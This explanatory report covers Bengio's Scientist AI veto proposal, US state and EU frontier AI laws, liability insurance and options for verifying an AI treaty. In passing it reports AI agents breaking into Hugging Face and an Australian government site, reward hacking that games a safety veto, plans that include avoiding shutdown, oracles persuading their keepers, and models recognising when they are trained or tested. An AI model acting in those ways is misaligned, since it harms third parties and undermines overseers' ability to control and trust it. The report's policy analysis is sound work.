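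The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero, that the computer has the correct weights, and that someone has specified what harm is. It does not require the observations to be independent, although a simpler version of the result does. In practice nobody could be sure that α was small enough, because that depends on the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. A smaller α is safer but blocks more harmless actions.

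The same paper tests the rule in a simulated gambling game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, so options with high rewards were also dangerous. There were only 1,024 possible reward patterns, so the computer could consider them all. Over 10,000 games, the most cautious settings led to few explosions but blocked almost everything and earned little, while lax settings led to frequent explosions. Settings in between performed much like the weighted average. The game illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward well, but it gives little reason to think the cautious rule sacrifices less reward than averaging for the same level of safety.

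### Deciding what counts as harm

People have to tell the predictor which event to avoid. Bengio and colleagues call this a "very difficult normative question" and do not try to answer it. They write that a definition that withstood a capable system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition will do, because only the veto uses it and nobody trains the predictor to get around it. The guarded agent might still look for loopholes, and the 2024 paper lists that among its unsolved problems.

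When a rule is vague, the 2025 proposal blocks any action that probably violates at least one plausible reading of it. A rule against helping to make biological weapons might cover only deliberate weapons work, or all research that makes a virus more dangerous. Under the broader reading, the veto would also stop some vaccine research. Blocking can also cause harm. If an agent runs a power grid, doing nothing may be the worst choice, but the 2026 analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option.

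Bengio's pathogen example raises a different problem. Everyone agrees that a man-made pandemic would be harmful, but the chance that an answer about virology contributes to one depends on who is asking. Suppose again that one user in ten million is a would-be mass killer. Without information about the user, the predictor should estimate the risk from any answer at no more than one in ten million, which is below a threshold of one in a million, so the answer would be allowed. A threshold strict enough for a pandemic could block the answer, but it would also block it for every doctor and student. The veto would work much better if the operator knew who its customers were.

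### Teaching a model human norms

Yejin Choi's proposal on the Davos panel would put the restraint inside the model instead. A model that understood human norms might use good judgement in cases that no rule-writer had foreseen. But Bengio's question to her about reward hacking is hard to answer, because rewarding a model for answers that human raters find decent may only teach it to seem decent.

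Scientist AI would also need to understand norms, because judging whether an action breaks a rule requires understanding what people mean by the rule. But it would only predict whether people would object, whereas Choi's model is supposed to object itself. Researchers can check a prediction more easily, because they can ask people whether they object.

Bengio's approach is still vulnerable to some reward hacking. If developers reward an agent for proposing actions that the veto allows, the agent will learn to propose whatever gets through, including harmful actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. Developers could leave the veto out of the agent's training, but the agent would then propose more actions that the veto has to block.

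The two methods would work well together. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions an agent proposes is harmful, and the veto misses one in 100 of those. Then one proposed action in 100,000 would do harm. If training in human norms made harmful proposals ten times rarer, that would fall to one in a million, provided the veto still missed only one in 100 of them.

### Building it in time

LawZero still has to invent much of the system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that labels the training text but does not include a finished algorithm. LawZero would also have to train a large model from scratch, because a predictor built on an existing language model might inherit imitated human drives. The paper's accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power keep growing, but do not establish how much of either would be enough.

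For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggested fine-tuning existing language models to estimate risks and briefly explain their estimates. Developers could have such guardrails much sooner, but would be relying on the kind of model Bengio distrusts. An experiment on LawZero's list of research gives one reason for caution. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at a chosen sentence, then asked the models to identify the sentence, which they often did with perfect accuracy. One disturbance imitated dropout, a training technique, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained.

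That experiment concerns existing models, and the gambling game was a small simulation, so neither tests a working Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues have proposed a more direct test by training many predictors from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though the test could not prove that claim.

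LawZero now has more money for this work. It started with US$30 million in June 2025 and had raised more than US$35 million by that August, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and testing parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to CAN$300 million (LawZero, 2026). That money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada, according to Soltys (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

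This is several times what LawZero had raised before, but the leading AI companies spend far more and already have a training method that works. The predictor would also have to keep up with those companies' AI systems, because it could miss the danger in a plan too sophisticated for it to follow. Bengio has said that building the system might take years. A weaker version could be useful earlier, since many harmful actions, such as breaking into another company's servers, are not hard to recognise.

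### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could turn the finished predictor into an agent with very little work, by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and adding the result to the next question. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk, and mention that a person might ask how to build a dangerous new weapon. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong, a critic gave the example of a program that grades chess moves. The program only classifies moves, but it becomes a chess player, without any change to the program itself, as soon as someone plays the move it grades highest.

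This objection only partly undermines Bengio's distinction. The person who plays the highest-graded move has chosen to win at chess, while Bengio is mainly worried about goals that nobody chose. But a system that picks plans because they are likely to succeed may pick one that includes avoiding shutdown, even if the predictor has no goal of surviving. Bengio and colleagues accept that such risks could return when people ask for plans. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* goes further and predicts that Scientist AI will run into the same alignment failures as agents.

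LawZero intends to build agents on top of the predictor. In its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it describes this as a direction of its current research and acknowledges that the safety argument does not by itself cover such agents. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio thinks his kind of agent might be more capable than today's. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt his method, but also a reason to use it for agents.

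Even a predictor that only answers questions can affect the world. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke warned in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that an AI confined to answering questions might persuade its keepers to give it more control. A predictor without goals should not try to do this, but its forecasts could still change events. If it announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank will survive, they may keep their money there, so either forecast could turn out to be right.

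Bengio and colleagues have a program outside the predictor choose between such forecasts by following written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also leaves this choice to the outer program. This arrangement keeps hidden goals out of the choice, but it gives considerable power to whoever writes the rules.

### An owner who switches off the veto

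The veto is one step in a computer program, and anyone who controls the program can delete that step or set the threshold to 100%. LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety is true, at best, of hidden goals in the predictor. To someone who wanted a weapon, an accurate and honest predictor without a veto would be more useful than today's models, which still make serious errors when they help plan biological attacks. The 2026 safety argument excludes deliberate misuse, and the 2025 proposal calls for security measures, laws and regulation to deal with it.

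The veto would be most useful to an owner who wants it to work. OpenAI gained nothing from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a reliable veto could have stopped them at the first break-in. A company racing its competitors has more mixed motives, because every blocked action slows it down and some would have been harmless. It might keep the veto but raise the threshold from one in a billion to one in a million, which would permit a thousand times as much risk per action. Its customers would probably notice only that the product had become more helpful, and an outsider would need access to the company's settings to find out why.

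## Binding national laws

A rule binds a company if it imposes a duty, assigns a body to check compliance, and sets a penalty for failure. A voluntary safety framework can contain strict duties, but the company that wrote it also does most of the checking and can rewrite any duty that becomes inconvenient. A competitor that has no framework faces no penalty for lacking one.

Duties also vary in strength. A duty to disclose requires a company to publish certain facts but still allows it to sell the product. A duty to be audited requires an outsider to check the company's claims. A duty to obtain permission keeps the product off the market until a regulator agrees that it is safe enough, as with new medicines. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that require disclosure, but only Illinois requires an audit. None of the three requires companies to obtain permission,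 which is what Bengio wants.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

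The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
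- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition covers Bengio's pathogen example and a loss of control that does enough damage. It does not cover his third danger, the concentration of power, and the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which puts the idea of uplift into law. Cyberattacks are only partly covered. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved Claude's main decisions, so a similar campaign that did $2 billion of damage might fall outside the definition.

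The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. The definition excludes biological design models, which are specialised and much smaller. ESM3's developers, for example, reported using about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

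Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

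Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes previously voluntary commitments binding, but the company still writes them and can weaken them if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The fines apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an equally dangerous model and face no fine under this law for failing to report an incident.

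The law is weakest at checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, the only person who can sue for the fines.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute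 Negotiations* notes that third-party audits and whistleblower protections were also dropped. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York is stricter than California in two respects. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether the model is safe.

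Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Incident reporting and filing start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

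The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the rules for the annual audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

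The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework. If that framework sets a dangerously high threshold for biological risk and the developer follows it, the developer passes.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. Its rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to be in this category. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce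 the risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The Commission has stronger powers than any of the American states. It can evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model, and the Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

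| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | Commission may evaluate |
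| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. An American fine of $1 million would be less than half an hour's revenue, so the state laws depend far more on companies' concern for their reputation.

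China announced in November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation, but the effect will depend on the duties and penalties that follow. Its existing rules, binding since 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion. These rules come closer to requiring permission than anything in the three American laws, though the assessment mostly covers what the system may say, including about politics.

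### Federal attempts to override the states

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Without such a law, President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

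None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, and no court has settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 with one that EPIC says lacks many of the original safety and testing requirements. If the lawsuits influenced that decision, the administration weakened a state law without winning in court.

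Congress could override the states, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have been working on a bill to do so. Their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their later FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws, so the bill's effect on them would depend largely on whether obligations that states have already passed count as new.

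On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which makes that version more likely to advance, though Trump could still veto it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect differing state laws to survive the election but think the election could also lead to a federal standard. In early December 2026, all three state laws still stood.

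### Proof of safety and licences

In September, Bengio asked developers to show independent experts that their systems are "safe to train and safe to deploy". None of the laws requires this. In the three states, a developer may publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object. It needs no one's approval to start training. An attorney general has to prove that a company broke the law, whereas under a licensing system the company has to prove that its product is safe.

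Bengio also wants developers to report all security incidents. The state laws cover only critical ones, which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so it would count as critical only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each condition.

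The industries Bengio named as examples to follow license their products in different ways. A drug company submits clinical trial results, and the regulator weighs benefits against side effects before anyone can sell the drug. An aircraft maker has to get each new design certified. Nuclear regulators have traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Bengio's proposal is closest to the nuclear system, with training a model in place of building a reactor. A training permit would also cover models a company keeps for internal use, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

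A regulator would struggle to decide on licence applications because tests for dangerous AI are immature. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and the test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. This would cut the dangerous share of licensed models from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of 865), but 70% of the refusals would be mistakes. If models learned to recognise the test and it caught only 40% of the dangerous ones, 3.4% of the licensed models would be dangerous, and the public might trust them more because they had a licence.

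Whether such a test is worth using depends on the harm a model could do. Wrongly refusing 95 models would be far too many if the risk were bad tax advice, but it could be acceptable if the models might help start a pandemic, especially if developers could fix the problem and apply again. A government could also begin with requirements that inspectors can check more easily, such as secure storage of model weights and safeguards that take experts at least a set time to defeat.

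Some legislators are considering licensing auditors as a step between audits alone and licences for AI models. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, but not the models. Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. Licensing auditors would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

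### Compulsory insurance

Bengio also asks that developers carry liability insurance. An insurer sets the premium by taking the expected loss and adding a margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, the expected annual loss is $5 million, and with a 40% margin the premium is $7 million. A developer with weaker safeguards and a 3% chance would pay $21 million. The safer developer pays $14 million less each year, which rewards better safeguards without a regulator having to specify them.

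The insurer has to be able to tell the two companies apart. Car insurers can learn from millions of drivers, but if five AI developers each had a 1% annual risk of an accident, there would be about one accident every 20 years, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime. Insurers would have to inspect the companies instead, as nineteenth-century insurers inspected steam boilers. They would have to rely on the same immature tests as a regulator, but they would lose their own money if they overrated a company's safety.

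Catastrophes are harder to insure. Suppose the accident would cost $100 billion, still with a 1% chance each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer must be able to pay the full $100 billion at any time. If investors demand an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital alone costs $5 billion a year, five times the expected loss. Insuring 100,000 houses is easier because most fires are independent, which makes the yearly total fairly predictable. AI accidents may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and the same flaw could cause several accidents at once.

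Nuclear power has had this problem since the 1950s. American reactor operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. The shared fund gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and a similar fund could do the same for the few large AI developers. But the limit means that operators do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents, which are the ones that worry Bengio most.

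Insurance also pays only for harm the developer is legally liable for. If a terrorist used a model, the victims would have to show that its help made a difference, and the developer would blame the terrorist. The New York law expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible. It doesn't give victims a right to sue over violations, and neither does the Illinois law, as Wilson Sonsini points out, though ordinary negligence claims remain possible. A separate Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield developers who met certain conditions from liability for critical harms, which would remove most of their reason to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance would therefore need a clear liability rule.

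### Innovation, competition and firms that leave

*AI — The Post-Davos Agenda* (Posner, 2026) describes the week of Bengio's interview as a clash between Europeans who demanded regulation and Americans who championed unrestricted innovation, and calls this a false choice. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, similarly told the Daily Herald that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards, not bans. These comparisons are fair, but they don't show that a particular safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Publishing a framework costs a large company little, but a six-month wait for a licence could delay a useful medical model as well as a dangerous one.

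Licences could also protect the industry's dominant companies. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 40% if it earns $50 million. The states avoid most of this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the expensive duties. That works for disclosure, but a licence meant to prevent mass casualties could hardly exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The government could charge fees in proportion to revenue and pay for part of the testing itself.

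Companies also complain about following different rules in different states, though the differences are currently small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. A company would gain little by moving its headquarters to Texas, since the New York law also covers models deployed in the state from elsewhere. Leaving the United States would not help either if the company still wanted American customers.

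National licensing is more vulnerable than disclosure to foreign competition. Because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, a foreign model of similar ability might be free to download by the time an American one got its licence. Congress could forbid American companies to host the foreign model, and Bengio wants the duty to prove safety to cover companies that host frontier systems as well as those that develop them. A hosting ban would keep the model out of most American businesses, but a terrorist in another country could still download and run it.

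## An international treaty and how compliance could be checked

Bengio's case for a treaty begins with an example he gave on the World Economic Forum's podcast, in which a model built in one country is used in a second and causes a pandemic or cyberattack in a third. Neither the developer nor the user has to obey the third country's laws.

Recent incidents fit parts of this story. In the espionage campaign of 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an American company's model. Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026 without any user wanting it to, and that Australia's prime minister made this public in New York three months later. Australia could complain but had no say in how OpenAI tests its agents.

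The argument for a treaty doesn't require every country to join. If a developer keeps its model on its own computers, its home government can make it vet users everywhere, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the strongest closed models. Open-weight models are harder to control, because if a single country permits their release, people anywhere can download them.

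Bengio thinks rivals could agree because they have done so before. Even at the height of the Cold War, he said, the United States and the Soviet Union saw that both would gain from an agreement on nuclear weapons that also kept other countries from acquiring them. "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa," he told Transformer in February. States are in much the same position as the two racing firms described earlier, except that no court can fine them, so each must be able to check for itself what the other is doing. Bengio therefore wanted work on verification, the means of checking one another's compliance, to start immediately rather than after a treaty is signed.

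### What a red line would forbid

The best-known list of possible red lines comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Some of its examples limit how people use AI, and would forbid governments to let AI decide on a nuclear launch or to use weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others limit the systems themselves, and would forbid developers to deploy AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers also could not build AI that copies or significantly improves itself without explicit human permission, or AI that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of it.

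These examples are much easier to endorse than to turn into treaty language. A model that explains virology to a student helps very slightly with biological weapons, so negotiators would need a threshold, perhaps a measured amount of uplift. A strict reading of the shutdown rule could forbid the release of any open-weight agent capable enough to escape human control, because nobody can switch off other people's copies. Some of the rule's supporters may not want that. The nuclear launch rule is clear, but compliance would be hard to check because governments keep their launch procedures highly secret.

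The campaign asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they had not agreed on any.

At the Security Council in September, Bengio proposed a broader rule: no company or country should develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm". Taken literally, that might cover every frontier model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But states that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop such weapons with any tool. Amodei's ban would add something only if it also placed duties on AI developers or gave someone the right to check compliance. He also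 asked for verification.

### Three treaties on weapons of mass destruction

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. The other members renounce the weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors compare a country's records of its uranium and plutonium with their own measurements. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, measurements accurate to within 1% leave an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

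President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, although American promises to defend allies also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. The treaty did not stop Iraq from running a secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the IAEA obtained wider powers only after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

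The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect model for AI because its inspections mainly restrain countries without the weapon. The United States and China have the strongest AI, so they would be among the countries least restrained by a similar treaty. The agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles are a closer match. From 1972 each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, but neither accepted inspectors on its own soil until 1987.

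The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for everyone. By 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, and they regularly visit ordinary chemical plants. Negotiators solved the dual-use problem by defining a chemical weapon according to its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. For example, a factory may keep a poisonous ingredient for making plastics, but holding far more than it needs for production would look suspicious.

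That definition would suit AI well in principle, but quantity would reveal much less about a model's purpose. A laboratory needs only one copy of a model, whether it is designing a vaccine or a pathogen. The convention's rules on trade secrets are a more practical guide. A company may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms if it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors, and AI developers would want similar protection for their parameters and training methods. Any member may also demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. After Syria joined in 2013, the convention's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons.

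The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a founding member but expanded a secret bioweapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president admitted the truth 13 years later. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could raise the same two objections to inspections of their own work.

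Some parts of AI are much easier to control than others, so the comparison has to cover chips and model weights separately.

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Toxic chemicals | Pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, in bulk | Barely, because it grows | Yes, one by one | No |
| Can an owner make more? | Only in large, specialised plants | Yes, in a chemical plant | Yes, in a laboratory | Only in a few extremely advanced factories | Yes, by copying a file |
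| Can an owner hide it? | With difficulty | Small amounts | Easily | Small numbers | Easily |
| What are the peaceful uses? | Electricity, medicine | Much of industry | Vaccines, research | Nearly all AI | Nearly everything AI does |

For arms control, AI chips resemble nuclear material fairly closely. Model weights are more like pathogens, and in some ways harder to control, because they don't have to be kept alive or handled safely. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A workable treaty would concentrate on chips and on the period before a dangerous model exists, because inspectors can do very little once somebody has copied the weights.

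The chips' peaceful uses make the bargain harder than the nuclear one. A country that wants nuclear power can buy fuel instead of enriching uranium itself. If a treaty restricted large-scale training, members would want assurance that they could still use good models for medicine and business, and the countries that own those models would have to give that assurance.

### Ways to check compliance

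#### A chip registry

A registry would record each advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory and again whenever somebody sells or moves it. This is feasible because very few companies can make such chips. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000, or 1%, to an undeclared site. If inspectors pick 300 registered chips at random and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

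A chip registry would detect large diversions of registered chips. It would miss chips smuggled before the registry started and chips made in secret factories. China makes its own AI chips, so its factories would have to take part. The registry also would not show what a chip is used for, since a weapons project and a translation service can use the same chips.

The threshold for monitoring computing clusters is hard to set. A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a low limit leaves little room for cheating, but it would also subject many university laboratories and small companies to arms control rules.

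#### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres are difficult to hide because satellites can spot their power lines and cooling equipment. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, then 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. But 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary warehouse.

Inside a declared building, inspectors would want to know whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Data traffic between the chips gives a hint, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates during pre-training, while a much smaller group can answer a question. But inspectors who relied on traffic alone could miss reinforcement learning, which has recently driven much of AI's progress. In this type of training, the model spends much of its time producing trial answers, which looks a lot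 like serving customers.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact method. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters it was working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and they would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A developer who had lied about the data or the length of the run would probably be caught. The method could work without handing the model to a foreign government if the inspectors did their calculations on a computer that both sides trusted. Such a computer would be hard to build, because each government would suspect the other of tampering with it. The method also could not cover chips outside the scheme, because they would not save fingerprints.

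#### Reporting training runs

Developers could also have to report large training runs, as they already do to the European Commission for runs above 10²⁵ operations. With the reports alone, inspectors would catch only careless lies, so the reports become more useful when inspectors can compare them with physical evidence such as electricity use. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 chips take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and at 1.4 kilowatts each they would use about 39 gigawatt-hours. If a site of that size had used 120 gigawatt-hours and its owner had reported only that run, the owner would have to account for the other 81.

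Better training methods gradually undermine any fixed threshold. Someone cheating with 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If new methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years the cheat could reach the same ability in about 129 days. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually be monitoring ordinary research. Reports of large training runs also would not reveal a stolen model, or a small amount of extra training that removes a model's refusals.

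#### Testing the models

Amodei asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and confirm that others were keeping their commitments. Unlike counting chips, testing models measures their dangerous abilities directly. But inspectors can test only the models they are shown, and recent models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

These methods would be much stronger together, since anyone cheating would have to obtain unregistered chips, hide a building's power supply and keep the staff quiet. Whistleblowers might well be more useful than any of the technology, provided a treaty protected them. But the methods are suited to checking governments and large companies. A terrorist who has downloaded a model doesn't need to train one and needs few chips, so a treaty would protect against that person only by preventing the model's release.

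### Europe and the United Nations

The first legally binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but signing only expresses an intention to join. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, before it takes effect, and it had not reached that number a year after opening. It has no inspectors, and even if it takes effect, it would do little about Bengio's worst cases because it leaves out national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

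The United Nations has set up two bodies open to the whole world, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bengio and Ressa chair the panel, which first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. Okic writes in *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* that the panel's findings were to inform the dialogue in Geneva that July, which was for all 193 member states as well as companies and researchers. The dialogue is meant for sharing good practice and developing common approaches, not for negotiating a treaty, and the panel can only advise.

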